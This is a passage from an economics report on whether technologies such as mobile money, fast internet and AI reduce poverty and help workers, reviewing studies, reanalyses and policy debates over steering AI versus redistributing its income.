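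The poverty estimate is much weaker than the evidence that Kenyans find M-PESA useful. Safaricom and shopkeepers decided where agents would open, and they had good reason to choose places that were about to grow anyway. In 2019, Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere criticized the study for ignoring businesses that failed, customers that new traders took from existing ones, rising debts from phone loans, and profits that went to Safaricom's foreign shareholders. The loss of customers is a serious objection to the claim about women's businesses, since a new vegetable stall may only take customers from the one beside it. Debt matters for the poverty estimate because people can borrow to spend more for a while without becoming richer. The objection about profits is less relevant, since the estimate is based on household spending.

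The evidence is stronger for a more modest benefit, that mobile money helps families cope with setbacks. In an earlier study, from 2014, Jack and Suri found that an illness or a lost job cut spending by about 7% in households without M-PESA but hardly at all in households that used it, because relatives and friends could send help quickly. Cátia Batista and Pedro Vicente later introduced mobile money to randomly chosen communities in rural Mozambique, where it also helped families cope with floods and other shocks. More people left to work elsewhere, and families invested less in their farms.

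### Fast internet and jobs in Africa

Between 2009 and 2012, ten undersea cables brought much faster internet to Africa. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied the effect on jobs in 12 countries. They compared people who lived within about 500 metres of a country's main fibre-optic lines with people farther away, up to 11 kilometres, before and after the cables arrived. The share of people with jobs rose 2 to 8 percentage points more near the lines than farther away, depending on the survey.

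Most of the additional jobs were in skilled occupations, but people without much education seemed to benefit too. In the surveys from eight countries, employment rose by about 6 points among people with only primary schooling and 7 points among those with higher education. People who had not finished primary school did not gain. Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that the jobs had simply moved from other places. Their result became a standard reason for optimism that the internet could reduce poverty.

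Most of this finding did not hold up when it was re-examined. Roodman (2024), in a comment also titled *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, objected that the 500-metre limit had no clear technical basis. In 2012 Africa had 51 million wireless broadband subscriptions and only 2 million wired ones, and a phone signal can reach many kilometres from a fibre line. In one of the surveys, 52% of people in the supposedly connected zone lived where the 3G signal was strong, compared with 69% in the comparison zone. The location data were also too imprecise for such a narrow limit. To protect privacy, another survey deliberately shifts its recorded locations by up to two kilometres in towns and usually up to five in the countryside.

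Roodman also found that the original analysis had dropped many interviews by mistake. Restoring them cut the estimate for the eight countries from 4.6 points to 3.0 and removed the tilt toward skilled jobs. He then widened the zones to match actual internet coverage better, and the average effect across three sets of surveys fell from 3.6 points to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. The apparent brightening of night lights near the lines in satellite images was mainly due to a switch to a different satellite in 2010.

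Fast internet may still create jobs. Roodman couldn't detect any effect of the cables on how often people near the lines went online, so the comparison is probably too weak to reveal an effect on work. Using maps of mobile coverage in Nigeria, Kalvin Bahia and colleagues found in 2020 that households spent more and were less likely to be poor after mobile broadband reached them. But phone companies choose where to build their towers, so this study has the same weakness as the one on M-PESA.

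### What planned programmes can learn from phones

Mobile phones spread among the poor largely without programmes aimed at poor people, and often helped them. In one of the clearest cases, phone companies built towers along the coast of Kerala, in southern India, between 1997 and 2001. Fishermen had usually sold their catch on their home beach, and sometimes threw fish away while buyers a few miles along the coast ran short. Once they had phones, they could call several markets from the sea and sail to the one with the best price. The economist Robert Jensen found in 2007 that waste almost disappeared, fishermen's profits rose by about 8%, and the price of fish fell by about 4%.

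How people paid for phones mattered as much as the total cost. A customer could buy a few cents' worth of credit when she had the money, share a handset with relatives, and charge it at a shop. But a Kenyan household had to pay $398 before it could use any electricity. Phone companies could sell credit in tiny amounts because one tower serves thousands of people, whereas a power company has to run a wire to every house.

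These services also suited what people already did. Kenyans who worked in Nairobi had long sent cash home with bus drivers and friends, and M-PESA made this quicker and safer. Peru's teachers, by contrast, would have had to change their lessons to benefit much from the laptops.

The first trial version of M-PESA was for repaying small loans, but customers used it to send money to each other, so the company rebuilt the service around that. Peru, by contrast, bought hundreds of thousands of laptops before Cristia and colleagues published their findings. A government can be as cautious as the company was by testing a programme on a small scale and buying more only if it works.

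Governments helped phones to spread even when they did not plan it. M-PESA was a commercial success, but it had government help. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom launch it without a banking licence, as long as Safaricom kept customers' money in trust at ordinary banks. Britain's aid department had provided about £1 million in push funding to develop the service, and Vodafone, which owned part of Safaricom, matched the grant.

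Competition also helped lower prices. *Liberalisation of the International Gateway and Internet Development in Zambia* (2021) describes how prices fell after Zambia ended a state company's control of links to the international network and let private companies run their own. In 2007, an internet connection slower than 512 kbps cost $100 to $500 a month. By about 2020, a connection roughly six times as fast cost around $20. New undersea cables and cheaper equipment also lowered prices across Africa in those years, so competition explains only part of the drop.

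Businesses do not always do better than planners. Economists study M-PESA because it succeeded, but Vodacom closed the same service in South Africa in 2016 because too few people used it. Companies can also leave out the customers who are hardest to serve, and public programmes often exist to reach those people. American power companies had left nine in ten farms without electricity before the government began lending. Public programmes can add the most where the upfront cost is large, as with a power line, and where people already have the means to use the service.

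| Technology and place | Method of delivery | Complementary investment present | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, rural United States | Federal loans for lines, alongside private power companies | Credit for wiring and appliances; large markets for farm produce | Worth about 24% of a farm household's annual income |
| Electricity, rural Kenya | Subsidised connections for households | Little: low incomes, scarce credit and unreliable power | Worth about a fifth of its cost; no meaningful effects after 32 months |
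| Electricity, rural India | National programme with free connections for the poorest | More customers for businesses in larger villages | Estimated annual return of 0% in villages of 300 people and 33% in villages of 2,000 |
| Laptops, rural Peru | Government gave them to schools | Little training or support for teachers | Better computer skills; no effect on school completion or university entry |
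| Mobile money, Kenya | Phone company, with a small aid grant | 110,000 agents; phones that people already owned | Protection against shocks; 2% of households lifted out of extreme poverty, a disputed estimate |
| Fast internet, 12 African countries | Undersea cables and national fibre networks | Varied between places | 3.6 points more employment in the original data; about half a point, possibly zero, on reanalysis |
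| Mobile phones, Kerala | Phone companies | Boats, and several markets within reach | Fishermen's profits up about 8%; fish prices down about 4% |

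## Steering AI toward workers or redistributing the income it creates

A government that wants workers to share in the income from AI can try to change which systems companies build and how they design them, an approach economists call steering. It can also let companies build whatever is most profitable, then tax the income and redistribute it. Advocates of steering rely heavily on historical cases in which workers waited decades to gain from new machines.

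### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) named the period after him and found that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to around half, and the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

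Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson drew on this history in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* to argue that technology can develop in several directions and that powerful people usually choose which one it takes. They argue that workers gain only if the technology creates work for them and they have enough power to claim a share of the income it produces.

Acemoglu and Johnson returned to the cotton industry, one of their main cases, in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. The cheap yarn created work for weavers, who still worked by hand at home, and many former spinners took up the trade. Then factory owners adopted power looms, and between 1806 and 1820 the real wages of handloom weavers fell by more than half. The weavers had few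 other jobs to go to and no legal right to bargain together, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson think that workers gained more widely only after about 1850, when railways, engineering and offices had created new kinds of skilled work.

Historians dispute the figures. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) used newer data and found that labour's share of income hardly changed. Much of the disagreement is about which prices to use. Allen adjusted wages for the price of what workers bought, which is right for measuring living standards, but the division of income depends on the price of what they made. Suppose a mill pays the same wage for twenty years while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. A worker can buy no more bread, but the mill must sell twice as much cloth to pay her. With this correction, Crafts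 puts labour's share at about 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44%. By Crafts's figures, profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners.

Real wages rose only 12% between 1770 and 1820, which Crafts attributes to slow productivity growth and a fast-growing population. He calculates that in earlier centuries the same population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter, so by that standard the small rise was a good result.

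Allen's explanation doesn't fit well with the idea that an elite chose the direction of technology either. He calls the rise in inequality "intrinsic to the growth process" because the new machines required a lot of capital, which high profits funded, and wages rose once enough capital had accumulated. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) also attributes labour-saving invention in Britain to rising wages, an incentive that Hicks described and that works without an elite choosing a direction.

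Caprettini (2023), in *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*, thinks the book is probably right that several paths were possible, but wants more examples of paths that societies did not take. One possible example from cotton spinning is the jenny, which was small enough for a cottage, while its rival, the water frame, needed a factory. In 1780 spinners complained to Parliament that the poor owned the jennies and the rich owned the patent machines. But factory machines soon became so much more productive that a country that kept using the jenny would probably have missed most of the productivity gain.

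Nobody disputes that weavers' wages collapsed. The Cato Institute's hostile review, *Power and Progress*, argues that even workers who lost at first gained enormously in the long run. This is true of workers as a class, but a weaver who was thirty in 1806 was unlikely to live long enough to share in those gains. The weavers' history is good evidence that a new technology can leave a large group worse off for life, but much weaker evidence that a better technology was available to Britain.

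### A model of when steering is worthwhile

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when a government should steer technology to help workers. They imagine a planner who values everyone's welfare but may give some people more weight than others. If she could move money between people at no cost, she would have no reason to steer technology. She would choose the technology that produces the most and then share out the output.

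Real transfers are costly, because taxes discourage work and investment and benefits miss some of the people who need them. An earlier draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020), *Steering Technological Progress*, takes the extreme case in which the planner cannot move money at all. She can change incomes only by choosing the technology, A, to maximise:

W = sum over all people of θ_i × u_i(c_i), where c_i = w(A) × ℓ_i

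Here ℓ_i is what person i has to sell, such as labour or the use of a machine, and w(A) is what the market pays for it under technology A. Multiplying them gives the person's income, c_i. The function u_i converts income into well-being, and θ_i is the weight the planner gives to that person. A small innovation is desirable if:

sum over all people of θ_i × u′_i × Δc_i > 0

Δc_i is the change in a person's income, and u′_i is the value to that person of one more dollar, which is higher for the poor. An innovation that raises a cleaner's income by $1 and lowers an investor's by $1.50 can therefore pass the test even if the planner gives the two people equal weight.

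The condition implies that a tool that makes workers faster can lower their pay. Ride-sharing apps let drivers spend less time looking for passengers, but if customers want only a few more rides at a lower fare, drivers as a group earn less. Korinek and Stiglitz think this happened.

Their example of automation shows what steering costs. Every task in the economy is done either by machines, which belong to owners, or by workers. Suppose that output is highest when machines do 40% of the tasks, and that the planner holds them to 30%. With total output at first set to 100, the draft's equations give these incomes:

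| | Machines do 40% of tasks | Machines do 30% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 60 | 68.5 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 29.4 |
| Total output | 100 | 97.9 |

Owners lose 10.6 and workers gain 8.5, so the change is worthwhile if an extra dollar for workers counts at least 1.25 times as much as an extra dollar for owners.

Workers receive 80 cents for each dollar that owners lose, which the planner can compare with what they would receive from a tax on owners. The first steps away from full efficiency waste little. Cutting automation from 40% to 39% gives workers 98 cents per dollar lost, but cutting it from 31% to 30% gives them only 63 cents. A planner who can also tax owners should therefore restrain automation until the next cut would waste more than the tax does, and use the tax for any further redistribution.

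| What workers receive from each dollar taxed | Best level of automation |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 40% |
| $0.95 | 39% |
| $0.80 | 35% |
| $0.50 | 27% |

The first main result of the 2026 paper is that steering is worth more where safety nets work badly. The numbers here are only illustrative and are based on the assumption that the planner knows exactly what each technology will do.

Korinek and Stiglitz also find that the value of steering rises and then falls as technology makes labour less valuable. At first workers fall behind, so an extra dollar in wages matters more. Eventually, though, wages become too small a share of income for steering to help much. A policy that raises wages by 10% adds 6% to a family's income if wages make up 60% of it, but only 0.2% if they make up 2%. Beyond some threshold, the best policy relies more on redistribution, and any remaining steering should focus increasingly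 on human well-being instead of workers' productivity.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) evaluates several ways to raise money for redistribution. A government could tax robots, computing power or tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. A token tax would be fairly easy to calculate, but it would make AI more expensive for a hospital that uses it to read patients' records. A government could also buy shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of citizens. Citizens could then receive some of the profits without the price of AI rising, but the government would have to find the money to buy the shares. Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

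Unlike the planner in a model, a real government needs voters and companies to agree before it can switch from steering to redistribution. According to the 2020 draft, very large transfers may be politically difficult to sustain. Workers whom employers no longer need also can't defend those transfers by going on strike. This is a good reason to set up the taxes or the fund while labour is still valuable, even if the payments are small at first.

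### What counts as pro-worker AI

The most detailed proposal for steering AI is Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. It defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is valuable only if it is useful and scarce. American air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

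Acemoglu and his co-authors sort technologies into five categories.

| Category | Example | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric tool that strips cable faster than a hand tool | Uncertain: they produce more, but the price of their work may fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster version of the electric tool | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Their existing skill loses value and labour's share of income falls |
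| Expertise-levelling | A blood oxygen meter that lets a technician do what once took a laboratory | Less expert workers gain, but experts may lose |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians have to learn to install | Demand for new expertise grows and labour's share rises |

They count only the last category as unambiguously pro-worker. Electricians who learned to install fibre-optic cable, for example, took no one's job, because the work was new. More than six in ten Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940, which helps to explain why automation did not steadily reduce labour's share of income over the twentieth century.

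New tasks often go to different people than those who lost the old ones. Since 1980 automation has mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs that require more education. New work can also be poorly paid. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, where people can learn the work quickly.

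Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the market supplies too few pro-worker tools, even though companies should want to buy them if they are productive. One reason is that employers may automate to pay workers less, even when this is inefficient. For example, a worker might earn $30 an hour in a job where her skills give her bargaining power, but be able to produce only $20 an hour elsewhere. If a machine can do her job for $25 an hour, the company saves $5 an hour by replacing her, but the economy spends $25 an hour on the machine to free a worker who then produces only $20.

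Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups build what those companies might buy. Acemoglu and his co-authors also blame an ideology among AI researchers that treats building a machine that exceeds all human abilities as the highest goal. This explanation is harder to test than the others, and a researcher might pursue that goal because it looks profitable.

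Their nine policies include research grants, prizes, stronger competition law and a greater say for workers in how employers use AI. They also want legal protection for people whose expertise companies use to train AI, and looser licensing rules, so that a nurse with a good AI tool could do some of a doctor's work.

- Governments could use their purchasing power in health care and education. Public insurance paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health in 2023. Washington has used this kind of power before. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalties for not doing so, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade.
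- Congress could tax labour and machines more equally. In 2020 Acemoglu and two other economists put the effective American tax rate at 25% or more on labour and about 5% on software and equipment. A company may therefore replace a worker with a machine that costs more before tax.

### The dispute over identifying it

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, but a tool that expands workers' abilities makes expertise less scarce. Teaching everyone to read reduced the advantage of the few who already could, so by this definition universal education would have mixed effects on workers, though nobody calls it bad for them. He also doubts anyone can tell in advance which category a technology belongs to. An AI system that helps teachers might create new and more demanding work for them, or it might lower their pay by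 letting many more people teach. Gans would begin by asking what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution, and he doesn't think the nine policies follow from a clear answer to that question.

*The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), makes the common objection that officials know too little to direct a technology. Its example is cash machines, which many people expected to eliminate bank tellers. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. But the number of American tellers has fallen steeply since about 2010, as customers moved to online banking, so the example mostly shows that a prediction can look wrong for a long time. AEI also expects productivity gains from AI to raise wages eventually, but such gains can come too late for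 the workers a technology displaces, as they did for handloom weavers.

One example used to argue for pro-worker AI also supports Gans's point about prediction. Acemoglu and his co-authors describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results. They think it is technically similar to the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers, and they cannot say whether employers will eventually use the assistant in the same way. If the same software can support workers or control them, a government can't classify it by examining its code.

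Gans's education example is less damaging, because Acemoglu and his co-authors say that a technology outside the pro-worker category can still be good for society. The Korinek and Stiglitz test also handles this case better than the five categories do. If an AI tool raises the pay of ten nurses by $4,000 each and cuts one doctor's pay by $45,000, workers as a group lose $5,000. The tool will probably still pass the test, because an extra dollar is worth more to a nurse than to a doctor and patients pay less.

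The best way to deal with the difficulty of prediction is to avoid depending on predictions. Acemoglu and his co-authors concede that it is difficult to target this kind of technology "in the abstract", but say that governments can work within particular sectors. A health service could try an AI tool in some hospitals and measure patients' health, nurses' pay and staffing before buying more. In a small example of a measurable result, a Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot in 2024 that makes phone calls for drivers with hearing impairments, and the gap between their customer reviews and those of other drivers disappeared.

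Taxing labour and machines more equally requires no prediction, and it addresses a specific distortion, as Gans demands. David Autor spoke of steering AI "modestly" at the event that launched the proposal, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026). A modest version is easier to defend than the five categories suggest, though the tax reform would also raise the cost of some machines that help workers.

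### Labour's share of income in 2026

American workers received 52.8% of business income in the second quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began measuring it in 1947, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Their share was 63.9% in early 2000, and at that share total pay would be about 21% higher for the same output. Profits rose by 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, while real weekly earnings hardly changed in the first half of the year, according to GDN Online (2026).

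The timing makes AI an unlikely explanation for most of the fall in labor's share of US national income. The share began to decline in 2001, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr noted in a speech (EconoTimes 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So well over half of the drop since 2000 happened more than a decade before ChatGPT. Economists attribute the long decline to weaker unions, factory work moving abroad and older kinds of automation, but disagree about how much each contributed.

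AI could still have caused some of the latest fall in workers' share of income, but two recent sources give no sign of a new cause. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compares the decline since the pandemic with earlier ones. It finds that the share responded to the business cycle much as before, and that a similar part of the decline came from business shifting between firms or industries. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains predate AI. However, an early effect of AI could be too small to stand out in national figures.

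AI may also lower labour's share of national income without replacing any workers. Companies that make AI chips earn large profits with few employees, so their growth reduces that share even if every other company spends the same fraction of its income on pay. To distinguish this effect from automation, economists would need to compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times and see whether pay fell as a share of income in the earlier adopters.

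## Whether AI can end poverty

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day. It adjusts this amount for local prices to match what $3.00 bought in the United States in 2021. About 811 million people, one in ten, live below this line in 2026, according to the Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The proportion has not changed since 2019.

AI could help people in poverty directly by giving them better advice, teaching and medical care. It could also speed up economic growth in their countries, or create wealth elsewhere that governments and donors then share with them.

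### Who is poor, and how poverty fell

In sub-Saharan Africa, 43% of people are extremely poor, compared with fewer than 2% in South Asia, according to Our World in Data. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in countries with armed conflict or very weak institutions, or both. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) notes that more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and bad government.

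Most poor working-age adults already have work. Their employment rate is only six percentage points lower than that of other adults, but they earn far less, often on a small farm or in a family business. The World Bank estimates that raising their employment rate to 75% would cut extreme poverty by a fifth. Raising poor workers' earnings to what similar workers earn elsewhere in the economy could cut it by nearly half. Low pay is therefore a bigger problem than unemployment, and an AI tool that makes a farm or a market stall more productive would address it.

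Most people who have escaped extreme poverty did so because their country's economy grew. About 60% of the world's people were extremely poor in 1950 and 10% in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. China had about a billion extremely poor people in 1990 and almost none by 2015. It had begun letting farm families sell their surplus crops in the late 1970s, and its export factories later hired millions of villagers. India's poverty began to fall quickly about a decade after China's. Outside these two countries, poverty has fallen much less since 1990.

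That progress has since stalled. China had no extreme poverty left to end, and African economies grew too slowly to keep up with their populations. If every country matched South Korea's historical pace, only 1.2% of people would be extremely poor by 2050, but very few countries have ever matched that pace.

### Advice, teaching and medical care from AI

Small business owners in poor countries rarely get expert advice, so a good AI adviser could help them a lot. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). About half, chosen at random, got a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed to suggest practical steps for small Kenyan firms. The others got a standard business guide. The researchers asked both groups about their revenue and profit four times over the next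 two months.

The AI adviser had no detectable effect on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with it. The rest did about 15% better, though that gain is less certain than the loss.

The first draft of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* suggested that the weaker entrepreneurs had asked about harder problems. A later version instead attributes the difference to which advice people chose and carried out. Some suggestions were generic, such as cutting prices, which loses money if it attracts few new customers. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) conclude that the weaker performers lacked the judgment to filter out bad advice.

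Most of these entrepreneurs were probably not extremely poor. More than half had finished college, and the average business made roughly $120 a month in profit at market exchange rates, based on figures from Otis and colleagues. Current models would probably give better advice than GPT-4 did, which might help the weaker owners too, but testing this would take a new trial.

AI has done better as a tutor. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in public secondary schools in Edo State, Nigeria. Pupils in an after-school programme practised English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which also used GPT-4. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of pupils outside the programme, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. On the full test, which also covered digital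 skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.

This is a large effect for six weeks, but these pupils also got extra hours of study with teachers present. The trial shows that the programme worked, but not how much the chatbot added beyond those hours. The best earlier result with educational software, from Delhi, has the same limitation. Any effect on poverty would take years to appear, since the pupils must first finish school and find work that pays more for better English.

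The most careful evidence comes from health care. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, see most patients. Its AI system reads an officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. In a study with OpenAI that covered 39,849 visits, officers with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025).

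*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of whether AI support helped patients get better. The trial ran in 16 clinics between April and July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Independent clinicians rated the AI group's notes and treatment plans higher, without knowing which officers had used AI. The AI group also spent less on antibiotics, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

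These findings are compatible because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer does, so even a real improvement in care prevents few failures. The trial had only about 200 failures, too few to detect a modest benefit. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that correcting errors makes patients healthier. The system might help more where care is worse than at Penda, if the drugs it recommends are available there.

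Weather forecasts can affect a poor farmer's income within one season. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* credits AI forecasts in the state of Telangana with saving some farmers as much as $560 each and leading others to spend up to a third more on their farms. These figures appear to come from the 250-village trial that preceded India's mass text messages of 2025. That trial used forecasts made without AI, so the figures are good evidence that farmers can profit from an accurate forecast, but not evidence about AI forecasts.

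### The case for small AI

The World Bank recommends that poor countries use cheap, specialised tools it calls small AI, which have to work where electricity, internet access and computers are scarce. Some are models small enough to run on a phone without a connection. Others are large models in a data centre that people can reach by text message or an ordinary voice call. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people are still offline, so a tool that requires a smartphone and a good connection won't reach many of the poorest.

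Pupils in Ghana used Rori, an AI maths tutor, by text message on basic phones for two half-hour sessions a week. Over eight months they gained nearly an extra year's worth of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. A phone app called Nuru identified diseased leaves more accurately than government farm advisers did. In Bangladesh, AI that reads eye images let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for diabetic eye damage.

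AI tools can also fail in places they weren't designed for. Another eye-screening tool rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from patients in rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests, which poor patients often have to pay for themselves. These are examples of inappropriate technology, but they are easier to correct than a seed bred for the wrong pests. A developer can often adapt an existing model with local data in months, while breeding a new seed takes several seasons.

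The World Bank draws a much larger conclusion from these cases. Its press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), says that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Yet the report itself says that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth or improving public services at scale "is hard to find". It also describes thousands of pilot projects and says the harder task is to learn which of them work.

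### Growth and the advantage of cheap labour

Most past reductions in poverty came from economic growth, so AI's effect on poor countries' economies probably matters more than any single tool. Korinek and Stiglitz warned in 2021 that this effect could be harmful. Many countries became richer by using cheap labour to make goods for rich countries. If AI and robots replace that labour, wages fall and poor countries lose the main thing they have to sell.

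Suppose sewing a shirt takes an hour of labor, which costs $15 in the United States and $1 in Bangladesh, and shipping the shirt to the United States costs $2. The imported shirt costs $3, so the factory moves to Bangladesh. If a robot in Ohio can then sew the shirt for $2.50, the factory moves back. To undercut the robot, Bangladeshi workers would have to accept less than 50 cents an hour. American shoppers save 50 cents a shirt, while the Bangladeshi workers lose either their jobs or more than half their pay.

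A government can tax the people in its country who gain from a technology and compensate those who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that no government can do this for the whole world. The companies that profit from AI are mostly in the United States and China, and a worker in Dhaka has no claim on the taxes those companies pay there. Total world income could therefore rise while some poor countries become poorer.

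Office work shows early signs of this. One large online freelancing platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. But the World Bank calls the overall evidence mixed. Some studies find no measurable effect on outsourcing, and others suggest that AI could increase it by making each foreign worker more productive.

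The opposing argument is that AI makes expertise cheap, which helps most where experts are scarce. A system that reads X-rays saves a specialist some time in a London hospital, but it may be the only way to get an X-ray read in a district with no specialist. AI could also automate a smaller share of jobs in poor countries. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in rich ones, and could make workers more productive in 16.2% and 18.7% of jobs, respectively. These are estimates of what the technology could do, and they include jobs where the worker has no electricity.

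Both arguments can be right, because Korinek and Stiglitz are concerned with what poor countries sell, while the optimists are concerned with what those countries lack. The balance will differ between countries. The Philippines has a lot to lose because it employs many people in call centres. Few of the extremely poor work in call centres or export factories, so AI is unlikely to take their present jobs. But their children may lose the chance to do the kind of factory work that lifted so many Chinese families out of poverty.

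In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises the annual growth that rich economies can sustain in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6%, and that of developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9%. Rich economies gain more, largely because they are adopting AI more widely. Developing economies would still grow faster than rich ones, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they would catch up more slowly.

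How soon someone rises above a fixed poverty line depends on how fast her own income grows. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, the average extremely poor person lives on $1.95 a day and needs 54% more to reach $3.00. Suppose she lives in a country where the population grows by 2.5% a year, as in much of sub-Saharan Africa, and her spending rises as fast as average income.

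| Growth of the economy | Years for her to reach $3.00 a day |
|---|---|
| 4.1% a year, without AI | 28 |
| 4.9% a year, the World Bank's optimistic scenario | 19 |
| 20% a year, Amodei's "dream scenario" | Less than 3 |

An AI boom of the size the World Bank considers possible would save her about nine years. That is a very large benefit, but it would not end extreme poverty soon. Amodei's scenario would end it soon, though no large country has sustained growth near 20% for long. The assumption that she shares equally in growth is also generous, since the spending of the poorest people in sub-Saharan Africa hardly grew between 2019 and 2025.

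### What it would cost to pay everyone the difference

If the average extremely poor person is $1.05 a day short of the extreme poverty line, the total shortfall is $1.05 a day multiplied by the number of extremely poor people. Economists call this total the poverty gap.

811 million people × $1.05 × 365 days = about $311 billion a year

This gap is in dollars at American prices. Most things cost much less in poor countries, so donors would need fewer actual dollars. If prices there average 40% of the American level, the gap is about $125 billion a year at market exchange rates, or 0.12% of what the world produced in 2023.

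However, paying exactly this amount would require knowing what every family lives on. Governments usually know only what they can see, such as a house's materials. Suppose two people live under the same kind of tin roof, one on $2.90 a day and the other on $1.50. If officials can see only the roof, they have to pay both people $1.50 to be sure of lifting the poorer one to the line. They spend $3.00 to remove a combined shortfall of $1.60.

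*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost under this limitation, using household surveys from 23 countries where half of the world's poor live. Reducing extreme poverty there to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times the shortfall it would remove, but only 19% of the cost of paying everyone in those countries a basic income. The Stanford Graduate School of Business puts the worldwide cost at $318 billion a year, or about 0.3% of global output.

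Those figures use the World Bank's previous, lower poverty line. In an earlier draft, Sahoo and colleagues found that using the new $3.00 line raised the cost by half. If the increase is the same everywhere, the total is roughly $480 billion a year.

By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to invest about $775 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. This suggests the world economy could afford the $480 billion a year, but the companies could not simply give their investment money away, because their investors expect to earn it back. A tax on AI revenue could not easily raise $480 billion yet either, because at a rate of 10% the industry would need revenue of $4.8 trillion a year, far more than it earns now. The payments look more affordable if AI enlarges the world economy. A 1% increase in world output would be worth more than $1 trillion a year, and less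 than half of that would cover them.

The calculation leaves out several costs and obstacles. Someone has to deliver the money, which may be impossible in a war zone, and donors would have to pay again every year for as long as people's own incomes stayed low. Large flows of foreign money can also push up a country's exchange rate, which makes its exports harder to sell. The transfers also have to add to existing public spending, since a family may gain little if its government closes a clinic to pay for them.

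It also leaves out any economic growth the payments might cause. Dennis Egger and colleagues reported in 2022 that each dollar of large cash grants in rural Kenya raised local output by about $2.50, with very little inflation. Recipients spent much of the money with neighbours, who then had more to spend. If payments to whole countries had even part of this effect, the cost would fall over time.

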